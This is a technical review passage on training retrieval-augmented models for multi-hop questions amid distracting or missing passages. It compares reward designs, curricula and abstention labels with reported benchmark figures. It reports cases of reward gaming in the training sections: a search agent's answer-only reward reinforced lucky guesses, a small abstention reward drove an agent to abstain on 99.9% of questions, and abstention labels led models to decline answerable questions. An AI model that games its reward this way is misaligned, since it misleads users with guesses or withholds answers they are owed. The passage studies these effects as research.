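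A smaller experiment in the paper may be more useful for building a training set. With half of the passages replaced at test time, a model that had always seen its training passages in the retriever's order scored 20.26 on HotpotQA. Shuffling the passages during training raised the score to 28.39, and also adding noisy passages raised it only to 28.76. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the three scores were 22.07, 23.33 and 24.17. When the order never changes, a model can learn to favor the first few passages regardless of their content. The retriever's top ten passages for a HotpotQA question also include at least eight that are not gold, so the training data already had many useless passages before more were added.

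## Reinforcement learning and curricula with distracting passages

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write example reasoning, and the model learns from its own mistakes. If it reads about the wrong end of the Oxley Highway and answers with the population of Nevertire, the low score makes that response less likely.

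A common version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model answers each question several times, and response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose the model answers the highway question four times and is right once. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

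If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for reading the passages carefully. Some researchers therefore also reward the model for pointing to the right evidence.

### Rewards for answering and citing

In *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason over all the passages in one prompt, then give an answer and the titles of the supporting passages. They call the result RAG-RL. They used about 5,000 training questions from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with seven responses per question.

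A response earns 5 points if its answer matches the reference exactly. Its citation reward is

$$5 \times \text{(share of gold passages cited)} - 2 \times \text{(number of wrong citations)}$$

There is also a formatting reward, and a badly formatted response earns nothing for its answer or citations. For a question with two gold passages, four well-formatted responses would earn the following:

| Response | Answer | Citations | Total |
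|---|---|---|---|
| Right number, cites both gold passages | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Right number, cites one gold passage | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Wrong number, cites both gold passages | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Right number from memory, cites two useless passages | 5 | −4 | 1 |

Under these rules, a lucky guess scores lower than a wrong answer based on the right passages. Citing every passage doesn't help either, because 18 wrong citations subtract 36 points.

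### Few distractors, many, or both

Every training prompt contained all the gold passages, and only the number of distractors varied. The easiest prompts had one distractor for a two-hop question and none for longer chains. The hardest had all the distractors in the dataset, up to 18. One training set used only the hardest prompts. Another, the "linear" set, went from easiest to hardest in equal steps, and a "min-max" set was half easiest and half hardest. The token F1 scores for the answers were:

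| Training set | HotpotQA, all distractors | HotpotQA, gold only | MuSiQue, all distractors | MuSiQue, gold only | 2WikiMultiHopQA, all distractors | 2WikiMultiHopQA, gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Hardest only | 66.0 | 74.3 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| Linear | 68.7 | 75.7 | 44.7 | 61.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 |
| Min-max | 68.9 | 76.2 | 47.2 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 75.1 |

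Training on either mixed set beat training on the hardest-only set on all three datasets, even when the test prompts contained every distractor. Huang and colleagues explain that a model learns to cite correctly sooner when it has few passages to choose from. With 19,900 training questions from MuSiQue, the min-max set led the hardest-only set by 9.1 points, and by 11.9 on four-hop questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the min-max set led by only 3.4 points, and the linear set trailed the hardest-only set by 2.6.

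A model can score higher on noisy prompts without becoming harder to distract. On MuSiQue, distractors lowered the untrained model's score by 15.3 points and the min-max model's by 17.9. The min-max model had improved more on gold passages alone than on noisy prompts, so it had mostly become better at using evidence. On HotpotQA, the drop stayed at 7 to 8 points whatever the training. The drop shrank only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 21.6 points to between 4 and 5, and the hardest-only set did at least as well there.

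The order of the examples made almost no difference. On MuSiQue, the model trained on the linear set scored 44.7 with the examples in order of difficulty and 44.3 with them shuffled, so the benefit came from the mixture, not from starting with easy prompts.

Much of the improvement also had little to do with distractors. When Huang and colleagues repeated the MuSiQue training with only the formatting reward, the min-max model still reached 41.3, achieving 72% of its full gain over the untrained model. The answer and citation rewards added another 5.9 points for that model and 2.9 for the model trained only on the hardest prompts.

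### Do the supervised studies disagree?

Shen and colleagues found that a larger share of training examples with useless passages made models more robust, and Jin and colleagues got their best results by training with forty passages. RAG-RL's results conflict with these findings much less than they first appear to.

Huang and colleagues never trained a model on easy prompts alone, and half of their best set consisted of the hardest prompts. They showed that a mixture works better than noise in every prompt, but not that less noise is always better. Shen and colleagues also used mixtures, but their noisy examples replaced the gold passages with useless ones, which taught the models what to do without evidence. The prompts in RAG-RL always included the evidence, so its results don't apply to that situation.

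Easy prompts also have an advantage in reinforcement learning that they lack in supervised training, where every example includes the right output however hard the prompt is. If the model has a 5% chance of answering a hard prompt correctly, all seven responses will be wrong 70% of the time ($0.95^7 \approx 0.70$), and the model then learns nothing from the answer reward. If fewer distractors raise the chance to 40%, all seven will be wrong only 3% of the time. Consistent with this, training only on questions the untrained model could sometimes answer gave a MuSiQue score of 41.4, against 38.8 for questions it had failed eight times.

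Huang and colleagues also tried supervised training on MuSiQue, using the model's own correct responses. The model scored 42.8 after training on the hardest-only set and 44.1 after training on the linear set. The min-max set had worked best for reinforcement learning, but here it led to a score of 26.4, barely above the untrained model's 25.9. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of correct responses to the hardest prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hardest-only set consisted entirely of such responses and did well. Perhaps most of the min-max examples came from the easy half, so the model rarely practiced ignoring passages. If so, the result agrees with Shen and colleagues' findings.

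### Rewarding the model for finding useful text

After testing reasoning models on NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues built a training set, NoisyInstruct, to make such models more robust. They started from an NVIDIA collection of mathematics, coding, science, conversation and safety tasks. Each NoisyInstruct example has a distractor, a hint, both or neither. A hint helps solve the task but does not contain the answer.

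They compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, and the same reinforcement learning with an added Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). To earn the added reward, the model must copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its response. A second model compares this text with the correct reference and gives either the full reward or nothing. The scores with hard distractors were:

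| Model | Test | Untrained | Supervised | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Average of 11 tasks | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue | 17.5 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Average of 11 tasks | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MuSiQue | 8.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of 11 tasks | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
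| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MuSiQue | 46.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Supervised training lowered the average for both Qwen models but more than doubled it for the DeepSeek model. The averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score. The untrained DeepSeek model scored 0.8 on one tool-use task, and supervised training raised this to 3.9. That change alone would have lifted its average from 6.3 to 14.7. On MuSiQue the supervised version did slightly worse than the untrained one.

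Lee and colleagues attribute the failures of supervised training to forgetting, but the choice of training outputs may matter too. Supervised training worked well in two of the three RAG-RL comparisons, where the model learned from its own correct responses to similar questions. NoisyInstruct instead supplies fixed outputs for very different tasks, which could disrupt how a reasoning model usually works.

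RARE raised the average by about two points for each of the three models, but it lowered the MuSiQue score for two of them. NoisyBench has 2,766 questions spread over 11 datasets, so differences of a few points on one dataset could be due to chance. With random documents, RARE beat the answer reward on MuSiQue for all three models, by 0.8 to 4.6 points. The evidence that reinforcement learning helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the added reward helps, at least on multi-hop questions.

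A reward based on the steps of a chain may suit these questions better. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, wrote 2,815 eight-hop questions and had a search agent answer them. They used documents the agent opened but did not cite as hard distractors, and search results it never opened as easier ones. Each prompt had about 128,000 tokens. A correct response earned 0.7 points plus up to 0.3 for naming the linking entities, and a wrong response earned nothing, so a model couldn't earn reward just by listing names.

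Qwen3-4B averaged 53.3 across five long-document tests before training, 53.7 after training with the answer reward alone, and 59.0 when a reward for entities was added. Hard distractors in the training data thus helped this model little until the reward also covered the intermediate steps. Adding the entity reward gave smaller gains over the answer reward alone for an 8-billion-parameter model (42.9 to 43.8) and a 30-billion-parameter model (62.3 to 63.7). These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be slightly too high.

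### Search agents under noise

Search-R1, a widely used method from 2025, trains search agents with a reward only for the final answer. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRIO*, tested it by replacing one or three of the top five passages with passages ranked around 1,000th. The exact-match scores, in percent, were:

| System | MuSiQue, normal | MuSiQue, one replaced | MuSiQue, three replaced | Bamboogle, normal | Bamboogle, one replaced | Bamboogle, three replaced |
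|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| DRAG | 11.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| TRIO-8B | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |

DRAG uses several models that debate one another without special training. TRIO trains separate models to write queries, judge whether the evidence is enough, and answer. Its answering model was also trained with reinforcement learning, on prompts with varying numbers of passages, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't make a system fragile.

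Replacing passages also removes evidence, but the other two systems faced the same replacements and lost far less. Search-R1's final MuSiQue score is below the 3.1% that *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports for an untuned Qwen2.5-7B without any passages. The passages ranked around 1,000th probably looked irrelevant, so a breakdown in the search process seems more likely than ordinary distraction. Many runs may never have reached an answer, as in Yoran and colleagues' tests with random passages. A count of unfinished runs would show whether this happened.

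Training may also have rewarded Search-R1 for not relying on its passages. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that the usual Wikipedia collection lacked the evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A model trained with Search-R1's reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 866 of them, some responses were right and others wrong, so training reinforced probable lucky guesses. Adding the missing documents raised average scores by 2 to 6 points, depending on the training method. When they instead dropped the questions without evidence, the original and expanded collections gave nearly the same results.

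In the supervised studies, examples without evidence helped models fall back on memory. A search agent can instead search again, and a reward for guessing discourages that. *SOAR* has the model answer each query from memory in a separate prompt, then shows it that answer beside the search results. The model declares which source it used and earns an extra reward if its final answer matches that source. In about 4% of responses, the reasoning had no basis in the supplied information, compared with 16% for Search-R1. Exact match on MuSiQue rose from 18.0% to 20.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

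Other methods reward each search separately. *IG-Search* (2026) bases the reward on how much more probable the correct answer is with the retrieved passages than with random ones. Such rewards don't reliably help. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the plain answer reward had the best average in three of five settings. A method that rewards each search for raising the probability of the correct answer scored 49.1 with Qwen3-8B, close to the answer reward's 49.5. Starting from an untuned Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 29.7, while the answer reward scored 45.5.

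One could also control the noise directly. *Search-GRT* (2026) intervenes in retrieval during training so that irrelevant results do not derail the agent. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, replaced the search engine with a language model that writes useful or noisy documents on request. The probability of a noisy document at training step $i$ of $m$ is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m} - 1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

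where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities. The noise rises slowly at first, covering only a third of the increase by the halfway point.

Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant 50% chance of noise, then tested both versions with Google search. Over seven datasets, the rising schedule averaged 34.5 against 32.6 for Qwen2.5-3B, and 36.1 against 34.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. On MuSiQue, it led by 2.4 points for Qwen but trailed by 0.4 for Llama. The scores seem to come from about 500 questions per dataset, so either MuSiQue difference could be due to chance.

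The experiment also does not isolate the effect of order. A schedule that starts with no noise averages at most 39% noise over the run, even if it ends at 100%, so the rising schedule may have produced less noise than the constant one. RAG-RL's shuffled training set is a cleaner test because it kept the same mixture and changed only the order, which hardly mattered.

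## When no passage holds the answer: answering from memory or abstaining

Retrieval most often fails to find the needed passage in the later steps of a multi-hop question. On MuSiQue, the passages that Mo and colleagues retrieved were enough to answer 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. A model without the passage it needs can answer from memory or abstain, and training can push it towards either.

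### The label decides

Most of the training recipes described so far keep the correct answer as the label even when the passage is useless, which pushes the model to answer from memory. An "I don't know" label, as in SQuAD 2.0, teaches it to decline instead. If the model already tends to decline, training on the correct answer changes its behavior more than training on "I don't know" does.

Shen and colleagues argue that a model without good passages should answer from memory, because one that always abstains can be no more accurate than its retriever and leaves its own knowledge unused. Their formula for retrieval robustness therefore uses memory as the fallback. Abstentions can also outweigh a correct answer, as the "I don't know" answers did in the RA-DIT experiment.

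The argument for abstaining is that training a model to state facts it never learned rewards guessing. For example, if neither the passage nor the model's weights contain the population of Port Macquarie, using the correct number as the label rewards the model for writing a plausible one. Yoran and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 could not answer, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

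### When memory can serve

Models can answer many questions in the standard datasets from memory or by using shortcuts. After losing the evidence for one hop, the models that Tao and colleagues tested still answered 69.7% of HotpotQA questions and 65.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly. A model that abstained whenever a needed fact was missing would lose all of these correct answers. On 81 questions from FRAMES, a dataset whose questions draw on several sources, removing the evidence for one step prevented only 7% to 8% of correct answers. After Tao and colleagues rebuilt these questions as they had the MuSiQue ones, removing the evidence prevented about 89%.

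Rare facts are a harder test of memory than famous ones. Shen and colleagues included ePQA, a dataset of Amazon product questions, partly because models are unlikely to have memorized the answers, and they concluded that the models knew almost nothing about specific products. The score of 53.2 without passages looks respectable only because most of the questions have yes/no answers. Training on useless passages brought the models back to within half a point of that score, but they had probably recovered mostly their ability to guess.

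For facts newer than the model, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 and gave them to three models trained before then. Each question had four options, so guessing gets 25%. The accuracies were:

| Model | Untuned | Further training on the event texts | Retrieval, no tuning | Fine-tuning on questions and answers |
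|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. Mistral's 27.6% accuracy then corresponds to knowing about 3.5% of the answers, and its 32.0% after further training to about 9%. Repeated training on the event texts added very little usable knowledge to the model's memory.

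I would need more evidence before concluding from the last column that memory can beat retrieval. Two language models wrote questions about each 200-token piece of text. The tuned models were trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so they had already seen questions and answers about the same events. They may also have learned what a correct option tends to look like. Each question came from a single piece of text, so one good passage could contain everything needed to answer it. The models could not decline to answer, so an untuned model with no relevant knowledge still scored 25%.

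### Training an order of preference

A passage may also contradict a model's memory, or an instruction may contradict both. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, trained models to prioritize instructions over passages and passages over memory.

To teach the model to put a question's assumptions above the passages, the researchers used questions with a false assumption. For the highway, such a question might be "If the Oxley Highway ended at Newcastle, how many people would have lived in the town at its end in June 2016?" The model should accept the assumption, ignore the passage that names Port Macquarie, and look for Newcastle's population. A program built these examples by taking chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, changing one or more, and having GPT-4o write the question and a passage for each true fact. To teach the model to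 prefer passages over memory, the researchers used unaltered facts and kept only questions that a set of base models got wrong without passages.

After tuning on 52,000 ordinary instructions and about 7,400 such examples, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 89.4 on a multi-hop test with false assumptions. The same model scored 28.4 when tuned on the ordinary instructions alone.

The training prompts also contained random passages as noise. On IfQA, a set of questions with hypothetical assumptions, adding three retrieved passages to the gold ones lowered the ordinary model's score from 68.0 to 50.7, but the preference-trained model's only from 80.5 to 77.9. Without random passages in training, the preference-trained model scored 69.0 with the retrieved passages added. The 69.0 is uncertain because the same four IfQA scores also appear for a different variant of the training, which suggests a copying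 error. On a separate reading test, where the two variants' scores differ, leaving random passages out of training lowered the score less, from 73.7 to 70.7.

This order does not cover abstaining. Zhou and colleagues treat an irrelevant passage as noise that does not conflict with anything, which leaves the model to rely on its memory. They also assume that retrieved passages are generally helpful, which is not true of distracting passages. Under this order, the travel article that puts 76,000 people in the Port Macquarie area would override a correct memory of 45,698. They tested passages against memory only on questions where the model's memory was wrong, so the test could not detect this harm.

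### Sufficient context

Deciding when a model should abstain requires a definition of missing evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A passage naming CERN is sufficient, while one explaining what causes the error is on topic but insufficient.

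Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so a program can do it while the system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. A sufficiency check can detect a missing passage, but not a distracting one that gives a clear but false answer, because that passage counts as sufficient.

By this measure, only about 44% of HotpotQA development questions had sufficient context with five retrieved passages. The share was almost the same on MuSiQue, even though its 20 paragraphs always include the gold ones. Either the automatic rater was strict, or some gold paragraphs do not state the fact they are supposed to supply, as Mo and colleagues also found.

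Even with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 61.4% of these MuSiQue questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.4% and Gemma 2 27B 10.1%. Some of these answers combined a passage with memory. One question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played on the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists actresses but not their roles, but a model that knows the series can supply the role from memory. Always abstaining when the context is insufficient would lose such correct answers and leave useful evidence unused.

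When the models did not answer correctly, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any context and 66.1% when the context was insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, which may also be harder, so the context may not have caused the whole increase.

### Do "I don't know" labels work?

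Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, more directly measured wrong answers given on incomplete evidence. They paired each training question with four contexts. For the highway question, these would be a passage about another road, the passage saying that the highway ends at Port Macquarie, both gold passages, and both gold passages plus harmless extra text. The labels tell the model to abstain on the first two and answer on the others.

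They also trained the switch itself. Let $s$ be the log-probability of the answer's opening minus that of the abstention marker. With $s_1$ for the half-complete evidence and $s_2$ for the complete evidence, the extra loss is

$$\max(0,\, s_1 + m) + \max(0,\, m - s_2)$$

where $m$ is a margin. Suppose $m$ is 1 and the model, with only the highway passage, gives the answer's first token a probability of 0.5 and the marker 0.25. Then $s_1 \approx 0.69$ and the loss is 1.69, which pushes the model towards abstaining. If the probabilities with both passages are 0.8 and 0.1, $s_2 \approx 2.08$ and the second term is zero.

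For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results in percent were:

| Training | Unsupported answers, HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | F1 on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence only, no abstention | 76.7 | 72.8 | 83.7 | 66.0 |
| Abstention labels | 8.3 | 16.7 | 5.2 | 59.0 |
| Abstention labels and the extra losses | 5.6 | 18.0 | 4.2 | 58.4 |

The labels accounted for nearly all of the effect. They also made both versions abstain on about 23% of the questions that the models could have answered from the passages. Correct answers from memory count as "unsupported" failures, so the 76.7% figure overstates how often the first model was wrong. That model had also never trained on useless passages paired with correct answers, so the experiment does not compare training to answer from memory with training to abstain.

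Joren and colleagues had much less success with such labels. They tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 whose context was insufficient:

| Training | HotpotQA: right / declined / wrong | MuSiQue: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 |
| All correct answers | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 |
| 400 "I don't know" labels | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 |

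The tuned model declined to answer less often than the untuned one, I think because its training labels contradicted one another. Since 44% of HotpotQA questions have sufficient context, about 1,100 of the 2,000 training examples should have lacked it, and roughly 700 of those still had the correct answer as their label. Joren and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, which selects against abstaining. Sato and colleagues, by contrast, gave every example with insufficient context the same label.

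### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the reward for abstaining replaces the label, and setting it slightly wrong can ruin the model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent from scratch with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. After training, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions.

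GRPO's formula explains how such a small reward can do this. Suppose four responses to a hard question include three wrong answers, each with a reward of 0, and one abstention with a reward of 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale, so the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer with a reward of 1 would have received in its place. *KARL* (2026) attributes collapses under rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to the same kind of group, with wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer.

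Zhang, Fan and colleagues' remedy is to set the reward for abstaining separately for each question, at $1 - p^{0.2}$, where $p$ is how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly. Abstaining earns 0.13 on a question with a 50% success rate and 0.45 on one with a 5% rate. If the agent abstains too often overall, a penalty can push this reward below that of a wrong answer. For an agent that had first learned to search from example runs, the method reduced the average share of right answers on three multi-hop datasets from 55.2% to 52.9%, and the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 28%.

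A fixed reward does not always collapse. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a reward that treats abstentions as wrong answers with one that scores them at zero. For Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved passages, the results were:

| Reward (right / declined / wrong) | HotpotQA: right / declined / wrong | MuSiQue: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.6 / 6.4 / 49.0 | 12.5 / 14.5 / 73.0 |
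| +1 / −1 / −1 | 62.9 / 0.1 / 37.0 | 26.1 / 0.2 / 73.7 |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 52.3 / 32.8 / 14.9 | 15.0 / 69.1 / 15.9 |

The first reward produced more right answers on both datasets, and the second far fewer wrong ones.

### What a wrong answer costs

Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. Score a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as $-\lambda$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which beats abstaining when

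$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose the passages are useless for 100 questions about famous places, of which the model can answer 60 from memory, and for 100 about obscure ones, of which it can answer 10. Abstaining on all of them scores 0. These invented figures give the following totals for always answering:

| Cost of a wrong answer, $\lambda$ | Answer if $p$ exceeds | Famous places | Obscure places |
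|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 40 | −35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20 | −80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | −260 |

Ordinary accuracy sets $\lambda = 0$, so guessing never lowers the score. That may be fine for a quiz, but for a question about a drug dose, $\lambda$ should be well above 3, and answering from memory is then not worth the risk even for the famous places.

By the same arithmetic, the model trained to abstain in the TruthRL results scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.48 on HotpotQA and about 0.19 on MuSiQue. At $\lambda = 1$ its MuSiQue score is −0.9, slightly worse than declining every question.

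Since $p$ varies from question to question, the rule also suggests answering some questions from memory and abstaining on others. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) trains a model to abstain only when neither the passages nor its own knowledge can supply the answer. Joren and colleagues leave the answering model unchanged and train a small classifier to predict its errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate that it is right. The system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, which the operator can adjust as $\lambda$ changes. This method raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points on the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma answered. For Gemma on MuSiQue, however, using the sufficiency label was no better than using the model's confidence alone.

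A system can also predict that retrieval has failed before the answering model runs. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) reports that the top five passages did not include all the gold passages for 39.5% of MuSiQue test questions, and proposes flagging such questions from the pattern of search scores and the length of the question. The system can then abstain or search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that checks whether the context is sufficient during an iterative search.
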